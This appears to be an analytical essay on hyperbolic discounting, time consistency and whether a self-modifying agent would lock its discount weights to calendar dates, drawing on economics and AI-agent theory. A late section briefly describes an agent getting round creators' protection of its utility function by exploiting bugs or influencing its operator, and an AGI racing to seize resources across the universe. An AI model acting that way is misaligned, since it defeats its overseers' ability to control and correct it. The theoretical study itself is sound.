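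Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say that this seldom seems to cause serious inconsistency, presumably because few strategic games reward endless postponement as their example does. The limit usually reflects how much the program can compute. Chess programs add an estimate of how good the last position searched is, which stands in for the rest of the game. A rewrite that treated the search depth as a preference would replace a program's goal of winning on move 40 with one that ignored everything after move 10.

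### Hyperbolic discounting without time preference

An agent may also discount hyperbolically because it doubts that rewards will arrive. Unlike the agents discussed so far, it may have no time preference. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed how such doubt could lead to hyperbolic discounting when the agent doesn't know how large the risk of losing the reward is.

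Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. The hazard rate λ measures the risk of this per day. If λ is constant, the berries survive for t days with probability e^(−λt). A blackbird that knew λ should therefore discount the berries exponentially.

Suppose the agent doesn't know λ and gives each possible value a probability density of (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). This is an exponential prior with mean κ, which makes low hazard rates more likely than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all values of λ gives

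∫ e^(−λt) × (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) dλ = 1/(1 + κt),

which is the hyperbolic discount function. The average falls more slowly at long delays because berries that last a long time probably face a low hazard.

For the same reason, the agent should lower its estimate of λ as time passes and the reward is still there. Surviving for m days has probability e^(−λm), so by Bayes' rule the agent multiplies its prior by that. The new density is proportional to e^(−λ(m + 1/κ)), which is again exponential, with mean

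1/(m + 1/κ) = κ/(1 + κm).

This is the same as κ′ in the ageing formula. The agent becomes more patient at exactly the same rate as the rewritten agent, so it doesn't need a rewrite.

Suppose, for example, that the 16 on Tuesday and the 30 on Wednesday depend on the same risky promise, and that the agent's prior has κ = 1 per day. On Monday the agent gives the promise a 1/2 chance of lasting until Tuesday and a 1/3 chance of lasting until Wednesday, so it values the rewards at 8 and 10 and plans to wait. If the promise is still good on Tuesday, its chance of lasting until Wednesday is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, so the agent values the 30 at 20 and waits as planned. An agent that ignored this evidence would use 1/2 again, value the 30 at 15, and take the 16, as the sliding agent does.

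Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a general version of this result. A person who updates correctly on survival is time-consistent if and only if any time preference she has, apart from the risk, is exponential. The risk can follow any pattern, including rising with age, as the risk of death does for adults. Someone who doesn't know how frail she is can become more optimistic by surviving, and at first this may outweigh the growing danger of old age, but her plans remain consistent either way.

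Halevy also describes a case where some promises are always kept and others never are. Suppose the agent thinks a promise has probability r of being one that is never kept. An immediate reward carries no such risk, while all later rewards carry the same risk, so the agent multiplies the weights of later rewards by 1 − r. Combined with exponential time preference, this gives quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1 − r. Once the agent learns that the promise will be kept, it discounts only by δ, as a quasi-hyperbolic agent does after its rewrite.

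Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's account can't explain why people abandon their plans. Their example, taken from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, is someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, many people would put the work off. On Sozou's account, the hazard is the chance that the chore disappears, perhaps because Congress repeals the tax. If the chore is still there in late March, she should expect it to last.

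Her relative valuation of the two dates shouldn't change between February and 1 April. The choice matters only if the chore still exists on 1 April, so her February plan already took into account what she would learn by then. This contradicts Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion that she should be even more resolved to do the work on 1 April.

They offer another explanation, in which the agent is uncertain when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch either the raspberries or some better blackberries that will probably ripen later. It starts with the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass and they don't, early ripening becomes less likely, and the blackbird may do better by switching to the raspberries. Calendar-indexed weights wouldn't prevent this switch, and the earlier self wouldn't want them to, since the blackbird is responding to new evidence.

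An agent with Sozou's uncertainty can still differ from the rewritten agent. The rewritten agent applies a single age m to every reward, but the uncertain agent may have to estimate a separate hazard for each source of rewards. After trusting one promise for a year, it would be patient about that promise but might start again from its prior with a stranger's promise. If it also learned in other ways, such as by seeing the crows nearby, its discounting would no longer follow the ageing formula.

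### Weights that add up to infinity

The sum of the hyperbolic weights grows without limit, but very slowly. With κ = 1 per day, it reaches 10 after about 34 years and 20 after about 750,000 years.

Even so, the infinite total can leave a time-consistent agent without a best plan. Suppose an agent can choose when to start collecting a daily payment that will continue forever. If it starts on day n, the payment is n/(n + 1) a day. Waiting one more day costs the agent a single payment but slightly increases all later ones. Because the weights on those later days have an infinite total, the increase is always worth more than the lost payment. So starting a day later is always better, but an agent that never starts gets nothing. Hutter describes a similar problem for agents that don't discount at all.

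Lattimore and Hutter's remedy is to raise the denominator to a power β slightly above 1, which gives a weight of 1/(1 + κt)^β. (This β is unrelated to the one in quasi-hyperbolic discounting.) κ changes with age exactly as before. In the example above, an agent with κ = 1 would start collecting after about a week if β = 1.1, and after about three months if β = 1.01.

An exponent close to 1 hardly affects the weight on tomorrow, but it has a large effect on the distant future. Hutter measures how far ahead an agent effectively looks by the time within which half of its remaining weight falls. For κ = 1, his formula gives the following approximate results:

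| Exponent | Weight on tomorrow at the rewrite | Total weight | Half of the remaining weight falls within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 | the agent's current age |
| 1.1 | 0.467 | 10.6 | 1,000 times its age |
| 1.01 | 0.497 | 100.6 | 10³⁰ times its age |
| 1 | 0.5 | infinite | no finite time |

A similar formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the time within which other shares of the weight fall. With an exponent of 2, 90 per cent of the weight falls within a period, starting now, about nine times as long as the agent's current age. Agents with exponents of 1.01 and 1.1 would make nearly the same choices between today and tomorrow, but they could disagree completely about a project that paid off in the distant future.

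Halevy replaces the exponential prior in Sozou's account with a gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. The weights then have the same form as Lattimore and Hutter's, with the distribution's shape parameter as the exponent. The total weight corresponds to how long the agent expects the source of rewards to last. With an exponential prior, hazard rates near zero are likely enough to make the expected duration infinite, even though the agent with κ = 1 gives the source only an even chance of lasting one day. A shape parameter above 1 makes such low rates less likely, so the expected duration is finite.

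Lattimore and Hutter's other remedy keeps the hyperbola but restricts the agent to environments where the expected weighted value of all rewards after a given date approaches zero as that date moves further into the future. An agent living off a fixed stock meets this condition if its utility is proportional to what it consumes, since it can't consume much forever, but an agent with a steady income doesn't. Raising the exponent solves the problem in both cases. A designer could choose the exponent before building the agent, but an agent that already had exactly hyperbolic weights would be giving its successor slightly different preferences from its own.

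## When would the agent become an exponential discounter instead?

A quasi-hyperbolic agent that assigns its present discount weights to fixed calendar dates will discount exponentially from the next period on, but a hyperbolic agent that does the same never will. The hyperbolic agent would need a reason other than its present weights to become an exponential discounter.

### A dollar each way

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky argued that an agent that doesn't discount exponentially has to fight its future selves. In his example, the agent pays a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to switch back to B.

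Suppose A is worth 100 and B is worth 70, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1 per year. In 2008 it values A at 100/4 = 25 and B at 70/3 = 23.3, so it pays 1 to switch from B to A. In 2009 it values A at 33.3 and B at 35, so it pays 1 to switch back. It has spent 2 to end up with the option it started with.

A sophisticated agent would refuse to pay the first dollar because it would foresee the second payment. Its selves might also avoid conflict, despite their different goals, by bargaining or asking a third party to enforce a commitment. If they do neither, the self of 2008 still gets B when it wanted A.

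Yudkowsky's claim is correct for weights that slide as time passes, as Strotz had proved, but not for the curve alone. If the agent fixes its 2008 weights to the calendar, in 2009 it still values A at 25 and B at 23.3, so it has no reason to pay the second dollar. The example gives the agent a reason to stop its weights from sliding, but no reason to prefer one consistent set of weights to another.

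One reader of the post concluded that the agent would not become an exponential discounter. The reader imagined an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to benefits between one and a hundred years away, and no weight to anything later. If this agent could modify itself, the reader argued, it would replace the variable for the present in its formula with a constant, the time of the modification. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki article by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, likewise calls exponential discounting one way to remove the inconsistency "amongst other possibilities".

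Yudkowsky objected to all discounting in an agent's basic preferences, including exponential discounting. He calculated that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, saving one person from torture today would justify torturing 168 people a century later.

The exponential answer therefore needs a further premise, one that rules out calendar-indexed weights or makes them less attractive.

### A design that always counts from now

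The agent's design might rule out weights tied to fixed dates. For example, a program might store a list of weights for delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every step, it predicts its future rewards and multiplies them by the list, starting from the present. If the agent can edit the weights but not the rule that the list starts from the present, any list it writes will be reapplied from each new present. By Strotz's theorem, only an exponential list will then make it time-consistent.

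It doesn't follow that the agent would write an exponential list, because it wants good outcomes by its present weights, and consistency matters to it only as a means. The cake from the earlier example shows the difference. After eating 48 units on day 0, the agent wants its successor to divide the remaining 52 into 24, 16 and 12. No exponential successor does this. But suppose the agent writes the sliding list 1, 3/4, 5/12:

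- On day 1, the three weights add up to 13/6, so the successor eats 6/13 of the 52 units, which is 24.
- On day 2, the two remaining weights add up to 7/4, so it eats 4/7 of the 28 units left, which is 16.
- On day 3, it eats the last 12.

This successor is time-inconsistent. On day 1 it plans to eat 18 the next day, and then it eats 16. Yet it eats exactly what the day-0 self wanted, so it does better than any exponential discounter could. This result depends on logarithmic utility and on the agent's knowing the size of the cake and how long it has to last. An agent that expected unfamiliar choices, or traders who would charge it for each change of mind, would have more reason to make its successor an exponential discounter.

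Building in a constant discount factor γ forces the agent to be a real exponential discounter only if the design also keeps dates out of the reward function. If the agent can edit that function, it could multiply every reward on day s by γ⁻ˢ/(1 + s). As in Drouhin's example, it would then behave as if it had calendar-indexed hyperbolic weights.

### A compromise with later selves

Wei Dai and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in an online discussion about whether an agent has to be consistent over time. Hanson considered conflicts between earlier and later preferences unfortunate but hardly irrational, since two people can rationally want different things at the same time. Dai had always thought of time consistency as part of rationality. On reflection, he argued that even concern for one's future selves couldn't justify letting their preferences differ from one's own, because there should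 be compromise preferences that would make the present and future selves all better off if they were all bound to them.

Others compared the present self to someone who could easily change a friend's preferences. Nobody would call that person irrational for choosing not to. One possible reply is that the change would be bad for the friend according to the friend's existing preferences, whereas future selves don't exist yet. That reply fails if the preferences of people who don't exist yet also matter.

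Suppose they do matter, and Monday's self looks for a compromise. It could give each day's self some influence and add up their weights on every date, with each self caring only about the present and the future. If Monday's self had all the influence, the result would be the calendar-indexed weights. If Monday's self had an influence of 1, Tuesday's 1/2, Wednesday's 5/12 and so on, every day would get the same weight:

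- Tuesday gets 1/2 from Monday's self and 1/2 from its own.
- Wednesday gets 1/3 from Monday's self, 1/4 from Tuesday's and 5/12 from its own.

Equal weights are exponential discounting with δ = 1, so a compromise can lead to an exponential discounter that doesn't discount at all, but not to one with δ below 1 if the agent has to plan far enough ahead. For example, if δ = 0.9 and a stock has to last more than forty days, the exponential successor's best plan makes the marginal utility on day 0 equal to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, times the marginal utility on day 40. Monday's self gives day 40 a weight of 1/41, or about 0.024, so it would gain if the plan moved a little consumption from day 0 to day 40. The selves of days 1 to 40 would also gain, because they care about day 40 and no longer care about day 0, and later selves would be unaffected.

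A different plan would therefore make some selves better off and none worse off, so the exponential plan is a poor compromise. The same is true of any other δ below 1, because an exponential curve eventually falls below the hyperbola.

It is also unclear why Monday's self would bargain. If it can rewrite its successor completely, it gets everything it wants without offering anything in return. It needs later selves' agreement only if they could resist or undo the rewrite. Monday's self might care about its later selves' preferences for their own sake, but then this concern is already part of what it wants on Monday. Its list of date weights would reflect the concern and would still be fixed to the calendar.

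abramdemski thought people might settle on a single discount rate because their present selves accept their future preferences. He suspected that almost any discount factor could then become a stable resting point. People might learn to keep very long-term plans, or to "live in the present", or something in between, depending on circumstances. In the extreme case the discount factor falls to 0 and only the present moment matters. The suggestion relied on a mental mechanism that pushes people towards consistency, and he conceded in the comments that assuming one might have been a mistake.

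Each δ would be stable because a self that uses it and expects later selves to use it too has no conflict with them. But the same is true of calendar-indexed weights. Stability explains why an agent already using δ = 0.9 would keep it, but gives a hyperbolic agent with full control over its successor no reason to switch to it.

### Trading money at a fixed rate

An agent can discount money exponentially whatever its discount function for utility. Suppose it can borrow and lend without limit at 10 per cent a day, and that the 16 on Tuesday and the 30 on Wednesday are sums of money. On Tuesday, Wednesday's 30 is worth 30/1.1 = 27.3, because the agent could borrow 27.3 that day and repay it with the 30. Even a sliding agent that wanted to spend everything on Tuesday would choose the 30 and borrow against it.

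In general, the agent should value a payment t days away at 1/1.1ᵗ of the same payment now, which is exponential discounting with δ ≈ 0.91. This follows from the interest rate and from preferring more money to less, so it applies to sliding, calendar-indexed and exponential agents alike.

They still spend the money differently. Suppose the agent in the cake example has 100 units of money, and can earn 10 per cent a day on whatever it hasn't spent. Its utility is the logarithm of what it spends each day:

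| Successor | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-indexed weights | 48 | 26.4 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| No rewrite | 48 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 10.5 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.91 | 48 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

If the agent doesn't rewrite its preferences, it still spends more on day 1 than it wanted to on day 0. The market stops it from changing its mind about which payment to take, but not about when to spend the money, so it still has a reason to rewrite its preferences.

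In the last row, the agent copies the market's discount factor into its preferences. The successor's impatience then exactly cancels the interest, so the successor spends the same amount every day. On day 0, the agent would give up 1.1 of its 100 units to have a successor with calendar-indexed weights instead of this one, and 1.3 to have it instead of no rewrite, so copying the market rate would gain the agent very little.

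Yudkowsky made the same distinction between discounting in pure preferences and a "pseudo-discount rate" that comes from inflation, opportunity costs or the risk of catastrophe. Discounting that comes from opportunity costs lasts only as long as they do. If the interest rate fell to 5 per cent, the agent's discount factor for money would rise from 0.91 to 0.95, but what it wants wouldn't change. If the interest rate varied from year to year, its discounting of money wouldn't be exponential either. The agent may also care about things that have no market, and for those it can use only its own weights.

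### Why should Monday matter for ever?

A thousand days after rewriting itself on a Monday, the calendar-indexed agent still measures time from that Monday. If it had gained the ability to rewrite itself on Thursday instead, it would measure time from Thursday. Someone might object that this accident of timing shouldn't govern the agent's choices for the rest of its existence, and that a rule should look the same from every date.

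In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Craig Callender builds what he considers the best case for exponential discounting. It combines a requirement that preferences not be arbitrary with the argument that other discounters are open to exploitation. He rejects this case and holds that non-exponential discounting is often rational. Smartt (2021) defends the non-arbitrariness requirement against him in *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting*. Only that requirement could count against a calendar-indexed agent, since such an agent never reverses its preferences and so can't be exploited through reversals.

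Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, later gave the requirement a more exact form. In a draft of that paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, he starts from the old idea that a rational person gives no importance to when something happens as such, and splits it into two principles:

- Tensed neutrality: it shouldn't matter whether an outcome is past, present or future.
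- Tenseless neutrality: it shouldn't matter where an outcome falls on the calendar.

Tensed neutrality is the principle that an agent's preferences between dated rewards shouldn't change as the present moves. An agent that follows it is time-consistent, but the sliding agent violates it. Tenseless neutrality is the principle that preferences shouldn't change if the rewards and the present all move by the same number of days. An agent that follows it is time-invariant, but the calendar-indexed agent violates it. Halevy showed that time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, so an agent that follows both principles would discount exponentially.

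Callender sees difficulties with both principles, because people can change their preferences without being irrational and calendar dates often matter. For example, Strotz wanted his champagne on his birthday. A defender of tenseless neutrality could say that the birthday matters rather than the date itself, but Callender thinks it hopeless to separate "pure" preferences about dates from other preferences. He prefers a reply by Katie Steele, who treats birthday champagne as a different outcome from champagne on other days. Dates then affect the utility of outcomes, and the discount function can stay the same from day to day.

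This reply protects the principle, but it also lets the calendar-indexed agent count as an exponential discounter again without changing any of its choices. If the utility of champagne can depend on the date, so can the utility of everything else. Anyone who wants to rule this out would have to explain why a birthday may affect utility but the date of a rewrite may not, which brings back the distinction between pure and impure preferences.

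Even if both principles hold, they don't tell the agent which δ to use. As Callender notes, they allow very steep discounting, none at all, or even weights that rise with delay. He reaches zero discounting only by adding a stricter principle, that the time between two rewards shouldn't matter either. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias (2021)* argues that people who believe in neutrality regard all time discounting as irrational. Anyone who finds it arbitrary to favour days near a certain Monday should perhaps also find it arbitrary to favour days near the present. That objection would also count against an exponential successor with δ = 0.9.

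The objection affects the rewrite only if the agent itself cares about it. On Monday, the agent cares about dated rewards and gives the nearest ones the most weight. An observer would see the rewrite's falling on Monday as an accident, but nothing in the agent's preferences counts against using Monday's weights. An agent that also disliked rules tied to a date would weigh that dislike against what it would lose by avoiding them. In the four-day cake example, even a faint dislike would be enough to make it choose exponential discounting, because it loses almost nothing with a well-chosen δ. The dislike would have to be much stronger with the thirty-day cake.

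### Groups whose members discount differently

The same question arises in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who get the same utility from whatever the household consumes. Both discount exponentially, Constantine with a factor of 0.5 per day and Patience with a factor of 0.8. The household maximizes the sum of their discounted utilities.

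If the choice is between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, the totals are 10 + 10 = 20 and 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so the household takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so it prefers the 15. The next day, it faces the first choice and switches to the 10, although neither member ever changes their mind.

Jackson and Yariv prove that a group must be time-inconsistent if its members have different discount factors and its preferences respect every unanimous preference without simply following one member. They suggest that this may also explain inconsistency in a single person who has several motives with different degrees of patience.

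Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, dispute this interpretation of the proof because Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that takes account of different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, so it must give up either time invariance or time consistency. If it gives up time invariance, it can carry out its plans.

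To do this, the group has to change how much each member counts. Millner and Heal prove that a group that adds up its members' discounted utilities is time-consistent exactly when, at time τ,

member's influence ∝ initial influence × (member's discount factor)^τ.

On day 0, the household gives Constantine's utility on day 2 a weight of 0.5² = 0.25. On day 1 he discounts day 2 by only 0.5, because it is now one day away. Multiplying his influence by 0.5 brings the weight back to 0.25. For Patience, the household multiplies by 0.8. In the example:

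| When the household decides | Influence (Constantine : Patience) | 10 on day 1 | 15 on day 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1 : 1 | 13 | 13.35 | waits for 15 |
| Day 1, same influence | 1 : 1 | 20 | 19.5 | takes 10 |
| Day 1, adjusted influence | 0.5 : 0.8 | 13 | 13.35 | waits for 15 |

With the adjustment, the household acts as if time had a fixed starting point on day 0, just as the calendar-indexed agent counts from the date of its rewrite. The likeness can be exact. Jackson and Yariv note that a group whose discount factors are evenly spread discounts hyperbolically. If they are spread between 0 and 1 and every member has the same influence, the group's weight at delay t is the average of βᵗ over all members, where β is a member's discount factor:

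∫₀¹ βᵗ dβ = 1/(1 + t).

If the group then adjusts each member's influence by βᵐ after m days, the weight becomes

∫₀¹ βᵐ × βᵗ dβ = 1/(1 + t + m),

which is Miller and Yampolskiy's formula for the rewritten agent. The agent's growing patience corresponds to the growing influence of the group's more patient members.

In a household of two, this shift eventually produces a nearly exponential discounter. After ten days, Patience has 99 per cent of the influence, and the household discounts at very nearly her constant factor of 0.8. Similarly, an agent whose discount function came from a few exponential motives would approach the δ of its most patient motive if it fixed its weights to the calendar, without having chosen an exponential curve. The evenly spread group never becomes nearly exponential, because it always has members more patient than whoever dominates at the time.

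Millner and Heal also answer the charge that a fixed starting date is arbitrary, using the example of Ada and Bertha, twins with equal wealth who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each of them half and lets them spend it as they like. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her share than Bertha.

A time-invariant planner would look only at the future, see the sisters in the same position as before but ten years older, and take some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. A time-consistent planner would not redistribute. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with the time-consistent planner, because Ada should take responsibility for what she has already spent. The date of the inheritance is a natural point from which to measure time, and starting again at every visit would be stranger.

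The example shows that a rule can refer to a past date without being arbitrary, but not that the date of a rewrite should matter in the same way. The planner's rule seems fair because Bertha saved and Ada spent, whereas Tuesday's self has received nothing from Monday's self that would justify giving it less say. Millner and Heal accept that the members' own choices can't determine which property a group should have, since each member's preferences are both time-consistent and time-invariant.

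The experimental evidence is open to the same doubt as the evidence about individuals. Jackson and Yariv had laboratory subjects choose on behalf of groups, and classified three quarters of them as present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent as time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv had published a similar experiment in 2014, and Millner and Heal object that its subjects made each choice only once, so their answers were evidence against stationarity, not time consistency. Millner and Heal find more support in a household spending study by Abi Adams and colleagues, who strongly rejected preferences that were both time-consistent and time-invariant, but found that the spending often fitted time-consistent preferences in which the members' influence shifted over time.

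Millner and Heal think time invariance describes some groups better. Suppose a country finds an oil deposit that will last for generations. In each period, only the citizens then alive decide how much to extract, and they weigh the future by their own views. If each generation holds the same mixture of views, the country's preferences will be time-invariant, and it may keep abandoning its plans. A sliding agent that can't rewrite itself is in the same position, because each day's self is in charge only for that day. The rewrite lets one self decide for all later selves, a power that no generation in the example has over later generations.

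## What could stop or distort the rewrite?

An agent has a clear reason to tie its present weights to calendar dates only if the rewrite is free, complete and reliable, and the agent cares only about dated rewards. Miller and Yampolskiy list several ways an artificial general intelligence could fail to meet these conditions and leave its preferences unchanged, at least at first.

### Reasons to leave the preferences alone

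The strongest reason the rewrite might not happen is that the agent may be unable to change its preferences. Its creators may have protected its utility function because they believed they had got it right, and this could block the rewrite whatever the agent wants. But the protection would have to cover more than the agent's code. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) note that an agent might change itself indirectly, by exploiting bugs or influencing its operator. They think even a limited ability to do this could become almost unlimited over time.

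A dislike of being changed stops the rewrite only if it outweighs the gain. Monday's self gains 2 by making Tuesday's self wait for the 30, so a dislike worth 3 would stop the rewrite if the agent never faced another choice, but probably not if many such choices lay ahead.

Miller and Yampolskiy think an agent might be reluctant to change its preferences even if it doesn't directly dislike doing so. Someone may most want to marry a very charitable person but find such people hard to live with because they so often put strangers' needs first. Editing out the displeasure would mean no longer minding neglect by a loved one, which might be too great a change. The comparison doesn't fit the calendar-indexed rewrite well, because that rewrite keeps the agent's present ranking of dated rewards. It fits the exponential rewrite better, since a hyperbolic agent would have to give up some of its present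 rankings.

The agent might not need a rewrite if it could bind its later self in another way. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce the later self's intelligence and resources, or restrict its information. The later self might go along with this because it would know what the earlier self wanted, agree with most of it, and realize that the earlier self had been better placed to decide. Like other ways of binding, this works only if the earlier self can foresee most of the situations that will arise. Restricting information also prevents the later self from responding to news that the earlier self would have wanted it to use.

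An AGI might also postpone the rewrite while it was under human control or busy. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that has just become vastly more intelligent and is racing to capture resources across the universe. As the universe expands, some of these resources move permanently out of reach, so the AGI would lose some by spending even a few nanoseconds on a rewrite.

This could justify a delay, but a delay changes what the agent locks in, because the self that makes the rewrite will use its own weights. If the agent with the four-day cake waits until day 1, that day's self will divide the remaining 52 units into 28.4, 14.2 and 9.5, instead of the 24, 16 and 12 that day 0's self wanted. By day 0's weights, the rewrite was worth 1.3 units of cake, and a one-day delay loses 0.8 of them.

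Their last reason, the lack of a shared clock, is the weakest. Clocks can disagree, as the travelling clone's did, so the agent has no absolute measure of its age m. But it could specify one clock, such as one that stays at home, and work out what that clock shows. A perfectly rewritten agent would also have no motive to tamper with its clock, because any change in its later weights would be a loss by its current weights.

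A partly bound agent might have a motive to travel at close to the speed of light. Suppose an earlier self locked away some resources for ten years, as measured by a clock at home. A later self that wanted them sooner could make such a trip, and the lock would open after much less than ten years of its own time.

### Putting the rewrite off

If a rewrite uses up resources or is unpleasant, those drawbacks come on the day the agent makes the change, and most of the benefit comes later. A sliding agent may then keep putting the rewrite off.

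Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic agent has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so it gives every future day half the weight of today. The rewrite costs 10 on the day the agent makes it, and brings a benefit of b on each day after that. If the agent has N days left after today, then by today's weights:

- rewriting today is worth −10 + ½bN;
- rewriting tomorrow is worth ½ × (−10 + b(N − 1)).

To today's self, waiting until tomorrow halves the cost from 10 to 5 but loses one day's benefit, worth ½b. The agent therefore prefers to wait whenever b is below 10. N doesn't appear in this comparison, so the total benefit makes no difference. With b = 4 and N = 1,000, the rewrite would bring a benefit of 4,000 for a cost of 10, but the agent would still rather do it tomorrow. It will never do the rewrite if each day it trusts the next day's self to do it.

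An agent that discounts exponentially wouldn't have this problem. Suppose a task's benefits would continue forever at a constant rate. If the agent would rather start the task tomorrow than today, then by its own discount weights the task isn't worth doing at all.

In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin studied tasks with this structure, which take effort once and then bring a benefit in every later period. They found that whether a person with present-biased preferences ever does the task depends on how the immediate effort compares with the benefit lost during a short delay, and very little on the long-run benefit.

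The thirty-day cake has the same structure. By day 0's weights, the agent loses 44 of its 100 units if it never rewrites itself, but only about 2 if it rewrites on day 1 instead of day 0. An agent that found the rewrite slightly unpleasant could easily accept a loss of 2 to delay it by a day, and then do the same the next day.

### How naive must the agent be?

A fully naive agent would see no point in a rewrite, because it already expects its later selves to follow its plans. An agent that keeps putting off the rewrite must therefore foresee some conflict with its later selves but be too optimistic about how soon they will do it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such an agent partially naive. It has a bias β but believes its future bias will be milder, with a value between β and 1.

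The agent with β = 0.5 and b = 4 saves 5 by waiting and loses 2 for each day it waits, so it will accept a delay of two days but not three. Suppose it believes its later selves will have β = 0.6. Such a self would save 4 by waiting and lose 2.4 a day, so it would accept a delay of only one day. Today's self therefore expects the rewrite by the day after tomorrow at the latest. It can accept that delay, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so the rewrite never happens.

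A much smaller mistake can be enough. If b = 9.9, today's self saves 5 by waiting a day and loses 4.95, so it waits if it expects tomorrow's self to act. If it believes tomorrow's self will have β = 0.51, it expects that self to act at once, because waiting would save 4.9 and lose 5.05. But tomorrow's self really has β = 0.5, so it waits too. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any overestimate of β, however slight, would lead the person to put off some task forever.

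They also show that adding an attractive option can make things worse. Suppose the agent with β = 0.5 could make a rough rewrite that costs 2 and brings 3 a day. Waiting a day would save 1 and lose 1.5, so it would make the rewrite today. Now add the option of an exact rewrite that costs 10 and brings 4 a day. With 1,000 days left, the agent values the rough rewrite today at 1,498, the exact one today at 1,990, and the exact one tomorrow at 1,993, so it does nothing today. If it always believes it will follow through tomorrow, it will keep planning the exact rewrite until only about ten days are left, and then make the rough one.

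This result assumes that the agent can choose only one of the two. People can often do a quick job first and improve it later, but a self-modifying agent might not want to improve a rough rewrite. Its successor would judge any further change by the rough weights, and would have no reason to replace them.

A deadline would ensure that the agent acted, though perhaps at a large loss. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), someone has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person writes the report in the first week. A naive person with β = 0.5 puts it off until the last week and misses the best film. A sophisticated person with the same β writes it in the second week, knowing that in the third they would put it off, because losing 13 a week later would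 count as only 6.5, less than losing 8 immediately.

People don't always behave as this model predicts. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) had participants do a task on one of three dates and found that sophisticated participants did it significantly later than naive ones. This is evidence against the model as a description of people, but it is less relevant to an artificial agent that does calculate this way.

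An outsider who understands the agent's bias could also help. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guide such an agent through certain critical tasks without causing it to give up.

### When the selves cannot bind one another

If a sophisticated agent can't rewrite or bind its later selves, it has to plan around what they will do. *Variance strikes back* (2025) recounts how Robert Pollak, and later Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, developed Strotz's idea of consistent planning into a game between the agent's selves. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, each step has one player, who chooses only that step's action but values all the rewards by its own weights. The selves' choices form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self could gain by changing its own choice alone, even at points the game never reaches.

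When the game has a last step, one can solve it by working backwards. In one three-step example, the first self's favourite plan is worth 9 to it, but the second self would take an immediate 3 instead, which would cut the first self's value to 5. The first self therefore takes a certain 4, which it values at 8.

If the second self's immediate reward is reduced from 3 to 1, that self values the reward at 3 and continuing at 6. It therefore continues, and the first self can safely start the plan it values at 9. The first self has switched from 4, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 3, although both were possible outcomes before and neither has changed. An agent with one fixed set of weights would not do this unless it was indifferent between the two outcomes. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of cases to prove that no single set of weights can reproduce every equilibrium. So, in general, foresight alone doesn't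 make an agent behave as if it had rewritten itself.

If the game has no last step, there is nowhere to start working backwards. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and the expected value of distant rewards shrinks towards zero. They cut off all rewards after some date, solve that game, and move the date further and further into the future. But there may be several equilibria, because what each self should do depends on what it expects later selves to do, and more than one set of expectations can be correct.

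The agent's preferences may not determine when it makes the rewrite. Suppose the agent with β = 0.5 and b = 4 knows exactly how biased its later selves will be. Each self will wait up to two days for another self to make the rewrite, but not three. If day 3's self would do it, the selves of days 1 and 2 would wait, so day 0's self would act immediately rather than wait three days. It is just as consistent for the selves who would act to be those of days 1, 4, 7 and so on, or those of days 2, 5, 8 and so on. The rewrite therefore happens on day 0, 1 or 2, depending on which of these patterns the selves follow.

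Lattimore and Hutter suggested that the first self could choose the equilibrium because it moves first. Here it would choose the one in which tomorrow's self makes the rewrite. But tomorrow's self would also like to leave the rewrite to the following day, and if every self could choose this way, it would never happen.

A known end date usually leaves only one equilibrium. Groneck and colleagues find only one in their model of saving over a finite life, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds only one, apart from ties, when the horizon is finite and payoffs include continuous random shocks. But that equilibrium can depend on the exact end date. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who will delay a task by two periods but not three. This person does the task in period 1 if there are 1,007 periods in total, but in period 2 if there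 are 1,008.

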